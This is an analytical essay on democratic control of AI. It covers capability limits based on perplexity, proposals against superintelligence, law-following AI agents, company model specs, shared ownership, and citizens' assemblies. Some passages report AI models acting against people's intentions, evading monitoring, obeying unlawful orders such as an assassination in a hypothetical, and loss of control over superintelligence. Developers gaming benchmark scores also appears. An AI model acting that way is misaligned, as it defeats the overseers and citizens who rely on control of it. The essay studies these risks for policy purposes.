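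On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies agree to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that the wish to empower people is a reason both to build AI and to set such limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than let it take control of the future away from people.

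The essay leaves out most of what would make such an agreement enforceable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. The essay says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The companies had agreed on nothing by early December, so that criticism was fair then, but it will be too harsh if they go on to agree on a number.

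### How perplexity would work as a measure

A shared limit requires an agreed metric, and Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended it a week earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a vast amount of data. It also argues that how well the model does this is the best single measure of progress.

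To measure perplexity, a tester gives the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose the text has three pieces, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −2.30, and dividing by −3 gives a log-perplexity of 0.77. The perplexity is *e* to that power, about 2.15, which is the uncertainty of a choice between slightly more than two equally likely options. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score.

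OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on this scale and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Companies that wanted to stop just short of that range could agree not to go below 0.70 until they could show that they could monitor their models properly.

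There might not be long to decide on such laws and limits. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of their prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the older rate (0.06/0.022) and less than five months at the newer one. The newer rate could be partly an artefact, since OpenAI measured its models on a small sample of its own computer code.

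Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do at a score of 0.70. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Any limit would therefore be a guess, and companies might discover only after training a model that the limit was too low.

### Kaplan's objections

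Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with using this measure as a limit.

First, a limit on perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149 on a combined measure of ability. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

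Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's data supports this. The company's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable. A floor slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the score got worse but the model didn't. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that text zero probability. A subtler trick would be to change how the model divides text into pieces. A model whose total is 70 for a passage of 100 pieces scores 0.70.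 Dividing the same passage into 80 longer pieces would raise the score to 0.875, even if the model predicted the passage exactly as well. An auditor could defeat this trick by measuring the total per character, but would need access to the model and its training methods to find others.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit could make AI more dangerous by leading companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training exercises contributed to recent incidents.

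In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that abilities improved about half as fast among those with similar perplexity scores as among the best such models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit that held perplexity fixed would make a year's progress take nearly two years. But companies would probably work harder on whatever the limit left free, so Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a limit could achieve, and isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies at all.

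Larsen and colleagues add that improved training methods would accumulate unused while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the agreement, or a rival stole the methods, AI could advance very suddenly. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable outside body judged companies' compliance, and they would prefer that the proposal also limit research into better pretraining.

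Kaplan would track perplexity along with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to track how much of the model-building work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. These measure the danger more directly than perplexity does, but they leave more room for argument about whether a company has crossed a line. A sensible agreement could use perplexity as an early warning and the other measures to decide whether development may continue.

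### The case for not building it

"Keep the Future Human", an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues for stopping much earlier, without building either AGI or superintelligence. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He would still allow powerful AI tools, such as software that predicts protein shapes, but not systems that combine high intelligence with broad ability and the freedom to act alone.

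One of Aguirre's reasons is that safeguards on a model don't deal with the consequences of using it as intended. A company can train its AI to refuse to help build a bomb. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre points out that such refusals do nothing about lost jobs or concentrated power, because those result from permitted and profitable uses. He also doubts that governments would forbid people to let AI run their companies. This is close to the agency-first view, but he draws a more radical conclusion from it than Ball does.

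His other main argument concerns the race between companies and countries. He thinks it can end in only four ways:

1. Governments stop it, by agreement or by force.
2. One side wins, and prevents everyone else from continuing.
3. The competitors destroy one another's ability to race.
4. Several of them reach superintelligence at roughly the same time.

Aguirre expects that an attempt to win the race to superintelligence outright would provoke an attack from other nuclear powers, because they would see that they were about to lose any say over their own future. If several competitors reached superintelligence together, he expects that they would either lose control of it or face each other as enemies with extremely powerful weapons. In his view, the only good outcome is to stop the race by agreement.

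The argument is persuasive about the dangers of trying to win, but it makes war seem more certain than history suggests. Governments have sometimes chosen to live with a rival's frightening new weapon. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Superintelligence might be different if it could disarm other countries completely, but their leaders would have to believe it could before they risked a nuclear war to prevent that.

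Aguirre's essay proposes legal limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a system. He would also make developers liable for harm from AGI-like systems even if they had taken reasonable care. No government has adopted these limits, and one that did would have to keep lowering them as methods improved. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to achieve the same result, then after three years a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much.

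Governments would therefore have to restrict research as well as computing. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but a researcher can email a better training method to a colleague. A state that tried to find every such email would need surveillance powers that could threaten a free society. A ban limited to very large training runs would need far less surveillance, but it would not work for as long. The AI Futures Project accepts that limit and asks only for a delay to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

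### Who could stop the AI, and who could stop them

Whether each measure protects democratic authority depends on who could overrule or remove the people with the power to stop the AI.

| Measure | Who could stop the AI | Who could overrule or remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | An overseer chosen by the organisation that uses the system | Their employer, and sometimes a court |
| Manchester Compact | Whoever each government or developer puts in charge | Voters, but only in democracies |
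| The three American bills | Federal officials | The president, Congress and the courts |
| A pacing agreement between companies | The companies' leaders | Their boards and shareholders |
| A treaty against superintelligence | The governments that signed it | Voters, but only in democracies |

A pacing agreement between companies does the least for democratic authority. Altman and Brockman say society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but their proposal gives society no way to decide. The companies could set a limit in private and loosen it when it became expensive. The SAFE AI Act would move that decision to officials whom Congress can question, which is a good reason to prefer a legal limit even if it were set at the same level.

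Article 14 of the EU AI Act has democratic backing, since an elected parliament and national governments approved it, but in daily use it mainly protects the overseer's control over the AI. Citizens benefit only if the overseer has reason to act on their behalf. The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in many decisions that seriously affect them. A woman who has lost her benefits could use that explanation in an appeal, even if the official overseeing the system won't override its decision.

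A treaty against superintelligence would protect future voters' freedom to decide, even though some of the governments enforcing it would be dictatorships. It would do much less about existing AI, since a president could obey the treaty in full and still use today's systems to watch journalists or replace disloyal officials. The American bills have a similar weakness because the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, would be poorly placed to stop a model the president wanted to misuse.

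## Checks on those who command AI, and shares in its wealth

A regulator who answers to the president can't be the only check on the president. Some proposals would build limits into the AI systems that carry out a ruler's orders, or make it possible to trace who gave them. Others would give citizens a stake in AI companies, so that citizens could still bargain with their rulers even if nobody needed their work.

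### An agent that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever its owner would gain by it. A henchman might still obey many laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid attracting the police. But it would have no reason to obey a law that nobody could enforce against its owner.

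In one scenario, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate the rival candidate. Human officers would have a duty to refuse, and could go to prison if they obeyed. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recounts that the ordinary law on employees and other agents assumes they must obey the law, whoever employs them. An AI can't go to prison, so its developers would have to design it to refuse.

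Replacing officials with AI could also leave victims with nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his sight. The warden forges a doctor's note and stops the medicine to punish him for an insult. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might get nothing, because the AI isn't a "person" under the relevant statute, the state may be immune, and the pharmacist was deceived.

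A law-following agent would first need a list of laws to obey. O'Keefe and colleagues rank the constitution, the central parts of criminal law and basic rules on compensating victims far above minor matters such as jaywalking, but do not settle the full list. Legislators would also need to write new laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts that are harmless when a person does them become harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents could learn to get around rules meant to stop people manipulating financial markets.

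The agent would then have to interpret those laws. If it relied on its own reading, it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it in thousands of offices. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance of bribing the judge or obtaining a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never reach a court. The American president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. In 2002, the department's lawyers approved interrogation methods that included waterboarding, and it withdrew the main opinion two years later. An agent that had to accept such opinions would have gone along with this one, but if it could reject them, it would sometimes overrule an elected president. O'Keefe and colleagues don't settle which would be better.

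Finally, the agent would refuse if the order was unlawful. This could replace an official who would have refused, but not the differences in judgment among officials. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 people, each with an independent 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is less than one in a thousand (0.7²⁰). If copies of one AI model filled all 20 posts and always decided alike, with the same 30% chance of refusing, the order would go through 70% of the time. A good model might be much more likely than a person to refuse, but one hidden flaw could make every copy obey. Using models from several developers and keeping people in some of the posts would reduce that danger.

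O'Keefe and colleagues want government agencies to show that an AI agent follows the law before giving it a sensitive job, because lawsuits against the government so often fail. Courts could also cancel orders issued by AI agents that hadn't passed this test. The testers would have to be independent of the president, since a government that wanted AI agents that would break the law for it could otherwise certify them itself.

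More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that participants repeatedly worried that legal duties for AI would distract from the companies that build it. Participants also noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. An agent that never bent a rule might apply it more strictly than legislators had intended. These objections matter more for private assistants than for an automated army. Few participants disputed that the threat of lawsuits would restrain government AI less than it restrains officials.

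The proposal protects people from a government that breaks its own laws but not from one that rewrites them. In March 1933, Germany's parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself. In July 1934, the cabinet declared political murders lawful a few days after they were committed. An agent that accepted those laws would have had little reason to refuse an order to commit more of them.

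### Tracing an action without watching everyone

When no agent refuses an order, citizens need to know who gave it. Ball proposes "bounded legibility", which requires that if an AI takes a high-stakes action affecting bystanders' physical wellbeing or property, the action can be traced to a responsible person or an organisation under human control. He limits the requirement to these actions because he thinks free expression needs anonymity, and that people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings.

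A pedestrian can't read a driver's name from a number plate, but the police can look it up after an accident. An AI agent could likewise carry a code that only a registry could match to its owner, and the registry could require a judge's permission to reveal the name.

Privacy is harder to protect because nobody can be sure in advance which actions will matter. Suppose someone anonymously asks an agent to hire ten vans, which might take people to a peaceful protest or carry stolen goods from a warehouse. If the registry records only requests that look dangerous, it may miss the robbers. If it records every hire, the government could obtain a list of people who helped organise the protest. One compromise is to record an agent's owner only when the agent spends money, signs a contract or operates a machine. That would keep conversations and writing anonymous, but it would still expose the protest's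 organisers. Ball acknowledges that his principles conflict but has yet to explain how he would balance them.

In the 1950s, Alabama demanded the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the association could keep the names secret. The ruling protected members because the state didn't already have the list, whereas a government that ran a registry of AI users would already have their names. An independent registry that deleted old records would be safer, though a government that ignored the courts could still raid it.

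Tracing an AI's actions to the person who ordered them is easier to justify when the government uses the AI. If a police drone injures a protester, the public has a good claim to know which officer sent it, and the officer has a weaker claim to anonymity because sending it was an exercise of public power. But a hostile government would probably want the opposite, with strict tracing for citizens and secrecy for its own drones. Legislators could guard against this by applying the tracing requirement to public agencies first and giving the records to a body the government doesn't control.

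### Rules that companies write for their models

AI companies already decide which orders their models should refuse. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the company's rules around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

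Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes how this is supposed to work. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it mustn't treat its guess about what she will eventually want as a decision she has already made. Models must also support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and report signs that someone has compromised their oversight. Mowshowitz found the spec's red lines unchanged from the previous edition, which ruled out using the models for mass surveillance or for eroding civic participation.

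Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also forbids the model to undermine human oversight, but Mowshowitz notes that it relies more on character and less on rules of action. It deals more directly with illegitimate power, telling Claude to refuse to help with a power grab even if the people seeking power work for Anthropic. Claude is supposed to consider whether they are using fraud or coercion, whether courts and elections can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution also allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn programming.

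Unlike an AI that only follows the law, Claude could in principle refuse to help a ruler who had first changed the law to make the request legal. But this requires the AI to judge who holds power legitimately, and it might be wrong about a disputed election.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than get around a rule. The company wasn't yet using the September draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Accepting shutdown is a sensible safeguard against a dangerous model, but it doesn't protect anyone from the person who controls the model. Under any of the three companies' rules, a general could shut down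 a model that refused an unlawful order and replace it with one that obeyed.

A company's authority to write these rules comes mainly from its ordinary freedom to decide what it sells. A printer may refuse to print a leaflet, and the customer can find another printer. This freedom is a good reason to let a company refuse to help with a coup, but a weaker reason to let a few companies decide what millions of people can do with a tool they need for work, because nobody elected those companies and users can't appeal to a court when a model refuses a request.

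OpenAI recognises part of this problem. Its March 2026 *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that OpenAI didn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to keep the rules modest, but OpenAI still decides where the boundaries are. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer democratically made law because elected representatives write it and courts can settle disputes about it. They cite the anger in 2024 when Google's attempt to make Gemini's pictures more diverse led it to portray German soldiers of 1943 as people of several races. Critics saw a company imposing its employees' politics on everyone else.

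Companies can also change their rules or make exceptions. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models, but the company trains some specialised ones differently. And if one company refuses a government's request, the government can turn to another supplier. In February 2026, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Only a law covering every supplier could have kept the government from looking for another company that would allow these uses.

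### A payment that stops and a share that votes

None of these checks gives citizens anything they can withhold, as striking workers withhold their labor. Economic measures might, depending on who controls the money. A tax on AI companies' profits can pay for pensions and hospitals, but citizens then depend on the government to pass the money on.

Alaska shows how easily a government can reduce such payments. The state created a fund for part of its oil revenue in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Its constitution protects the money originally invested but not the dividend. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker faced a large deficit and cut the payment by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor who had promised larger payments, an option they wouldn't have had under a ruler they couldn't remove.

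An invented example shows what owning shares could add. A country has 10 million adults, and its AI companies distribute $200 billion in profits a year. In one version, the government takes 40% of this in tax and divides it equally. In the other, citizens directly own 40% of the companies in equal shares that they can't sell. In both versions, the president then decides to punish 4 million adults in regions that support the opposition.

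| | Government payment | Share with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Each adult's yearly income | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Citizens' votes at company meetings | None | 40% |
| How the president could cut off the 4 million | Leave them out of the next budget | Seize their shares, or order the companies to withhold $32 billion |
| Who could resist | Legislators, and courts if the payment is a legal right | Legislators, courts, the companies and the owners |

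The votes would also matter if the president wanted the companies to run an automated police force. Suppose the law requires 75% of the votes cast by shareholders to approve such a contract, and every shareholder except the citizens supports it. Citizens could block it by voting more than half of their shares against it, even if the rest went unvoted. If they voted only 40% of their shares, they would cast 16 of every 76 votes, or 21%, and lose. They could make this less likely by letting a union or another association vote on their behalf.

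Even then, the shares would give citizens less power than the percentage suggests. Citizens couldn't choose the directors on their own, and founders often keep special shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta while owning a small minority of the company. Blocking a contract would also achieve little if the government had its own AI system.

### Who votes for the public's shares

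A public wealth fund could buy the same 40% and pay the same dividend, but someone would have to vote the shares on the public's behalf. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Its managers at the central bank cast the votes, under rules set by the elected government and parliament, and Norwegians don't own individual shares in the fund. This works well in a stable democracy that spreads its investments around the world. But if a president controlled a fund that owned 40% of the country's AI companies, they could use its votes to help remove directors who refused unlawful requests. Such a fund could be more dangerous than a tax, because it would give the president control of the companies as well as the money.

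Giving shares to individuals avoids this but creates another problem, as Russia found when it privatised state companies in the 1990s. Citizens received vouchers that they could exchange for shares. Many needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and control of much of the economy passed to managers and a few rich investors. The stake that Growiec and colleagues favour, which people can't sell, would prevent this. Legislators would also have to stop people from signing away their votes in return for a loan.

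No form of ownership is secure once a government controls the courts and the police. In 2003, Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos. They then demanded billions of dollars in back taxes from Yukos and sold its largest production business, which ended up with a state oil company. Shareholders' votes could not protect them from the tax office. Holding citizens' AI shares abroad would make them harder for their own government to seize, but it would also give a foreign government power over them. Western countries used this kind of power in 2022 to freeze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

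Citizens would therefore be wise to secure their shares of AI's wealth, and independent courts to defend those shares, while the government still depends on human police and officials. A ruler who has replaced them with AI has much less reason to grant either.

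## Ways to give the public a say over AI

People can help write the rules for AI as well as vote for the officials who enforce them. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. But a government can't work out from a poll what those safeguards should be, and many respondents have had little reason to think about it. Citizens' assemblies, online votes, public drafting of a model's rules and AI-assisted mediation are all meant to produce more considered answers.

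### Forty people chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, selected at random to resemble the population, who study an issue and recommend policy. The Swiss university EPFL held one on AI in November 2025, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how it worked. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers chose 40 of the 177 in a lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education and political views. The 40 members questioned experts, chose five issues, worked on them in small groups and approved the final wording of 20 proposals.

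The weighting reduced the bias from relying on volunteers. For example, 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered and 37.5% of the final group. But a lottery can't correct for everything that makes someone volunteer, and 40 people can't represent every minority. A random group of that size has about a 45% chance of including nobody from a community that makes up 2% of the population (0.98⁴⁰).

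The participants asked for a federal AI office and a levy on AI providers whose products cause lasting job losses. They also opposed letting AI make decisions in their place. EPFL had no power to adopt these proposals, and its organisers offered them as a basis for political debate. Their final report, in February 2026, did not record the assembly changing any government decision.

### Votes that look for agreement across groups

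Far more people can take part in an online tool such as Polis. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. With two groups, A and B, it gives a statement the score

consensus = *P*(agree in A) × *P*(agree in B)

where each *P* is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees. Suppose A has 700 members and B has 300. A statement that 95% of A and 40% of B support has 78.5% support overall but scores only 0.38. One that 75% of each group supports is slightly less popular but scores 0.56, so it ranks higher.

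### A constitution drafted by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to let the public draft rules for a model. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and who contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275, and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which a statement could reach if about 85% of each of the two opinion groups agreed with it.

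About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities, and wrote more rules about what AI should do than about what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested, and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. It matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. This is good evidence that the public can write workable rules without making a model less capable, but weaker evidence that the model obeyed them, which the researchers could not directly measure. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow each principle.

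*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly addresses this, since a large group that votes together can block a statement. But it doesn't protect a small minority whose members are spread across both groups. If 5% of each group needed a rule that everyone else disliked, the rule would fail.

### An AI that drafts the compromise

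People who disagree often need a mediator to find wording that most of them can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether AI could do this. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. They ran experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, typically in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A discussion had four steps:

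1. Each member privately wrote a paragraph giving an opinion and usually the reasons for it.
2. One AI model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The members ranked the best drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revised the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members voted again.

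To compare the AI with people, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and offered these mediators a bonus for writing popular statements. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. That lead is modest, and because the human mediators were amateurs, a professional might have done better.

The discussions also brought people's views closer together. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points, roughly the effect of one person joining the majority in every fifth group of five. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge. But groups converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, so having a mediator may matter more than whether it is an AI.

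Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the system gave their views a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. In the study's virtual assembly of 200 people who resembled the British population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

These participants did not hear from experts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does nothing to inform them. A group could therefore agree on a policy based on a false belief. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts two further objections. Volpe argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with letting people reason for themselves, and Palomo Hernández argues that the design contains hidden political choices.

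An example supports Palomo Hernández. Five people rate two statements out of ten. The first gets four 9s and a 1, and the second gets five 6s. A system that maximises the average picks the first, while one that protects the least satisfied person picks the second. Both rules are defensible, but the designer has chosen between them before anybody speaks. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, reply that designers can at least make such a rule explicit, so that people can see and change it, whereas a human mediator's preferences are harder to inspect.

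*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people still need time to read and write when an AI mediates. This could let people who can't spare four days take part. But if a person's AI representative concedes a point, nobody has persuaded that person, and they may feel no more bound by the result than if they hadn't taken part.

### What companies did next

In March 2024 Anthropic used a little of what it learned, adding a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote the January 2026 constitution, with help from Claude and a few outside experts. Anthropic also used an AI to interview nearly 81,000 users in one week in 2025 about how they used AI and what they hoped for.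 The interviews showed that a company can consult a huge number of people quickly, but the participants had no vote on the rules.

OpenAI went somewhat further in August 2025. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model that applied the company's Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, though the AI's earlier training on human preferences may have raised that figure. OpenAI then adopted some changes to the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest.

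This process changed a decision, but OpenAI remained in charge. Its staff chose the questions, inferred the proposed rules from people's answers, and decided which rules to accept without checking the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change its higher-ranking rules, so the public could influence how a chatbot handled a rude joke more easily than the limits OpenAI set for everyone.

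### Governments that listened

Taiwan is the best evidence that a public process on AI can affect the law. In March 2024, when scammers were using fake celebrity advertisements to cheat people out of their savings, the government sent 200,000 text messages asking what it should do. According to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, the website of Audrey Tang, who was then digital minister, organisers chose 447 volunteers by lot to deliberate in 44 online rooms. The participants wanted platforms to label unsigned advertisements as probable scams and to pay for losses caused by deepfakes. They also wanted the government to slow down services that refused. About 85% agreed with the package.

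In July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law. According to Wang, a reporter for Focus Taiwan, it requires platforms to stop hosting advertisements they know to be fraudulent or face fines of up to NT$100 million, about $3 million. Tang credits the deliberation with helping the law through a parliament where no party had a majority. That is plausible, but Tang was defending a policy of Tang's own ministry, and politicians already had good reason to act against scams. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs had promised only to treat the participants' views as "important references". The participants had influence because a minister wanted to use their ideas, and a less sympathetic minister could have ignored them.

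Governments can reject or weaken a citizens' assembly's proposals, as happened with France's climate assembly. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", then rejected three of them immediately, and parliament weakened others. Ireland has a better record, because its government has put some assemblies' recommendations to a referendum. In 2017 an assembly recommended liberalising abortion law, and two-thirds of voters approved the change the following year. Ireland has been slower on AI. A parliamentary committee first called for an assembly on the subject in December 2025, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the committee was still calling for one in June 2026.

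### Choosing the question

An organiser can decide much of the outcome by choosing what to ask. Huang and colleagues asked Americans how a chatbot should behave, so participants couldn't say that Anthropic shouldn't build a more powerful one. They also removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution couldn't give the model that ability. This was reasonable for their experiment, but the participant who submitted it may have wanted Anthropic to add the ability.

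Organisers can reduce this problem by letting participants set part of the agenda. The Swiss assembly, for example, chose its own five issues. Some questions still suit the public better than others. *what an ai citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at judging how much risk a society should accept, setting limits on emergency powers in advance, and reviewing afterwards whether officials respected those limits. They are poorly placed to diagnose a technical failure. Forty citizens couldn't have determined whether OpenAI's Astra could break into a hardened browser, but they could have decided what safety evidence the company should produce before releasing Astra.

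### Ballot measures written by AI

AI can also distort the ways people already take part in politics. In some countries and American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) regards these votes as a safety valve for public anger, but worries that AI will make them too easy to exploit, because it can draft the law, find likely supporters, and tailor messages to each of them. He imagines a 2029 campaign in which anonymous backers use AI to propose mass deportations in a European country. Thousands of fake personas posing as mothers and retired soldiers argue for the measure online, and it passes with 58% of the vote.

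Signatures are evidence of public concern partly because they are hard to collect. Suppose a campaign needs 100,000 signatures and AI cuts the cost of each from $8 to $2. Reaching the ballot would then cost $200,000 instead of $800,000, so a rich donor could put four measures to a vote for the former price of one, and voters would have less time to study each. But AI would also make drafting cheaper for a tenants' association that can't afford lawyers, so a government that just raised the number of signatures required might shut out groups like that.

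David Altman's fear of tailored persuasion has less support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring hardly made arguments more persuasive, and that most of the effect wore off. But a campaign could time its messages for the last week before a vote, and fake crowds might persuade people in ways that a single chatbot doesn't.

He proposes watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. Watermarks would help only if campaigns couldn't remove them. Oregon has tried another approach that could help. About 20 randomly chosen voters question both sides of a ballot measure and write a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet. It would be hard to get fake participants onto such a panel because the organisers choose real people from official records, whereas anyone can open many accounts on a poorly protected website.

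AI could distort a consultation even if every participant were real. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that found the outputs of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in 88 countries. If one of these models summarised the world's opinions, it might make them sound more secular or individualist than they are. Landemore suggests using several models and having people check the results, though a few companies would still control all the models.

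### A world assembly or a local one

Landemore wants AI companies to begin a global consultation through their chatbots now, followed by online deliberation and eventually a global citizens' assembly. The result would have no legal force, but she compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to chips or joint safety research. Governments would have to impose these penalties, so the plan depends on their support as well as the public's.

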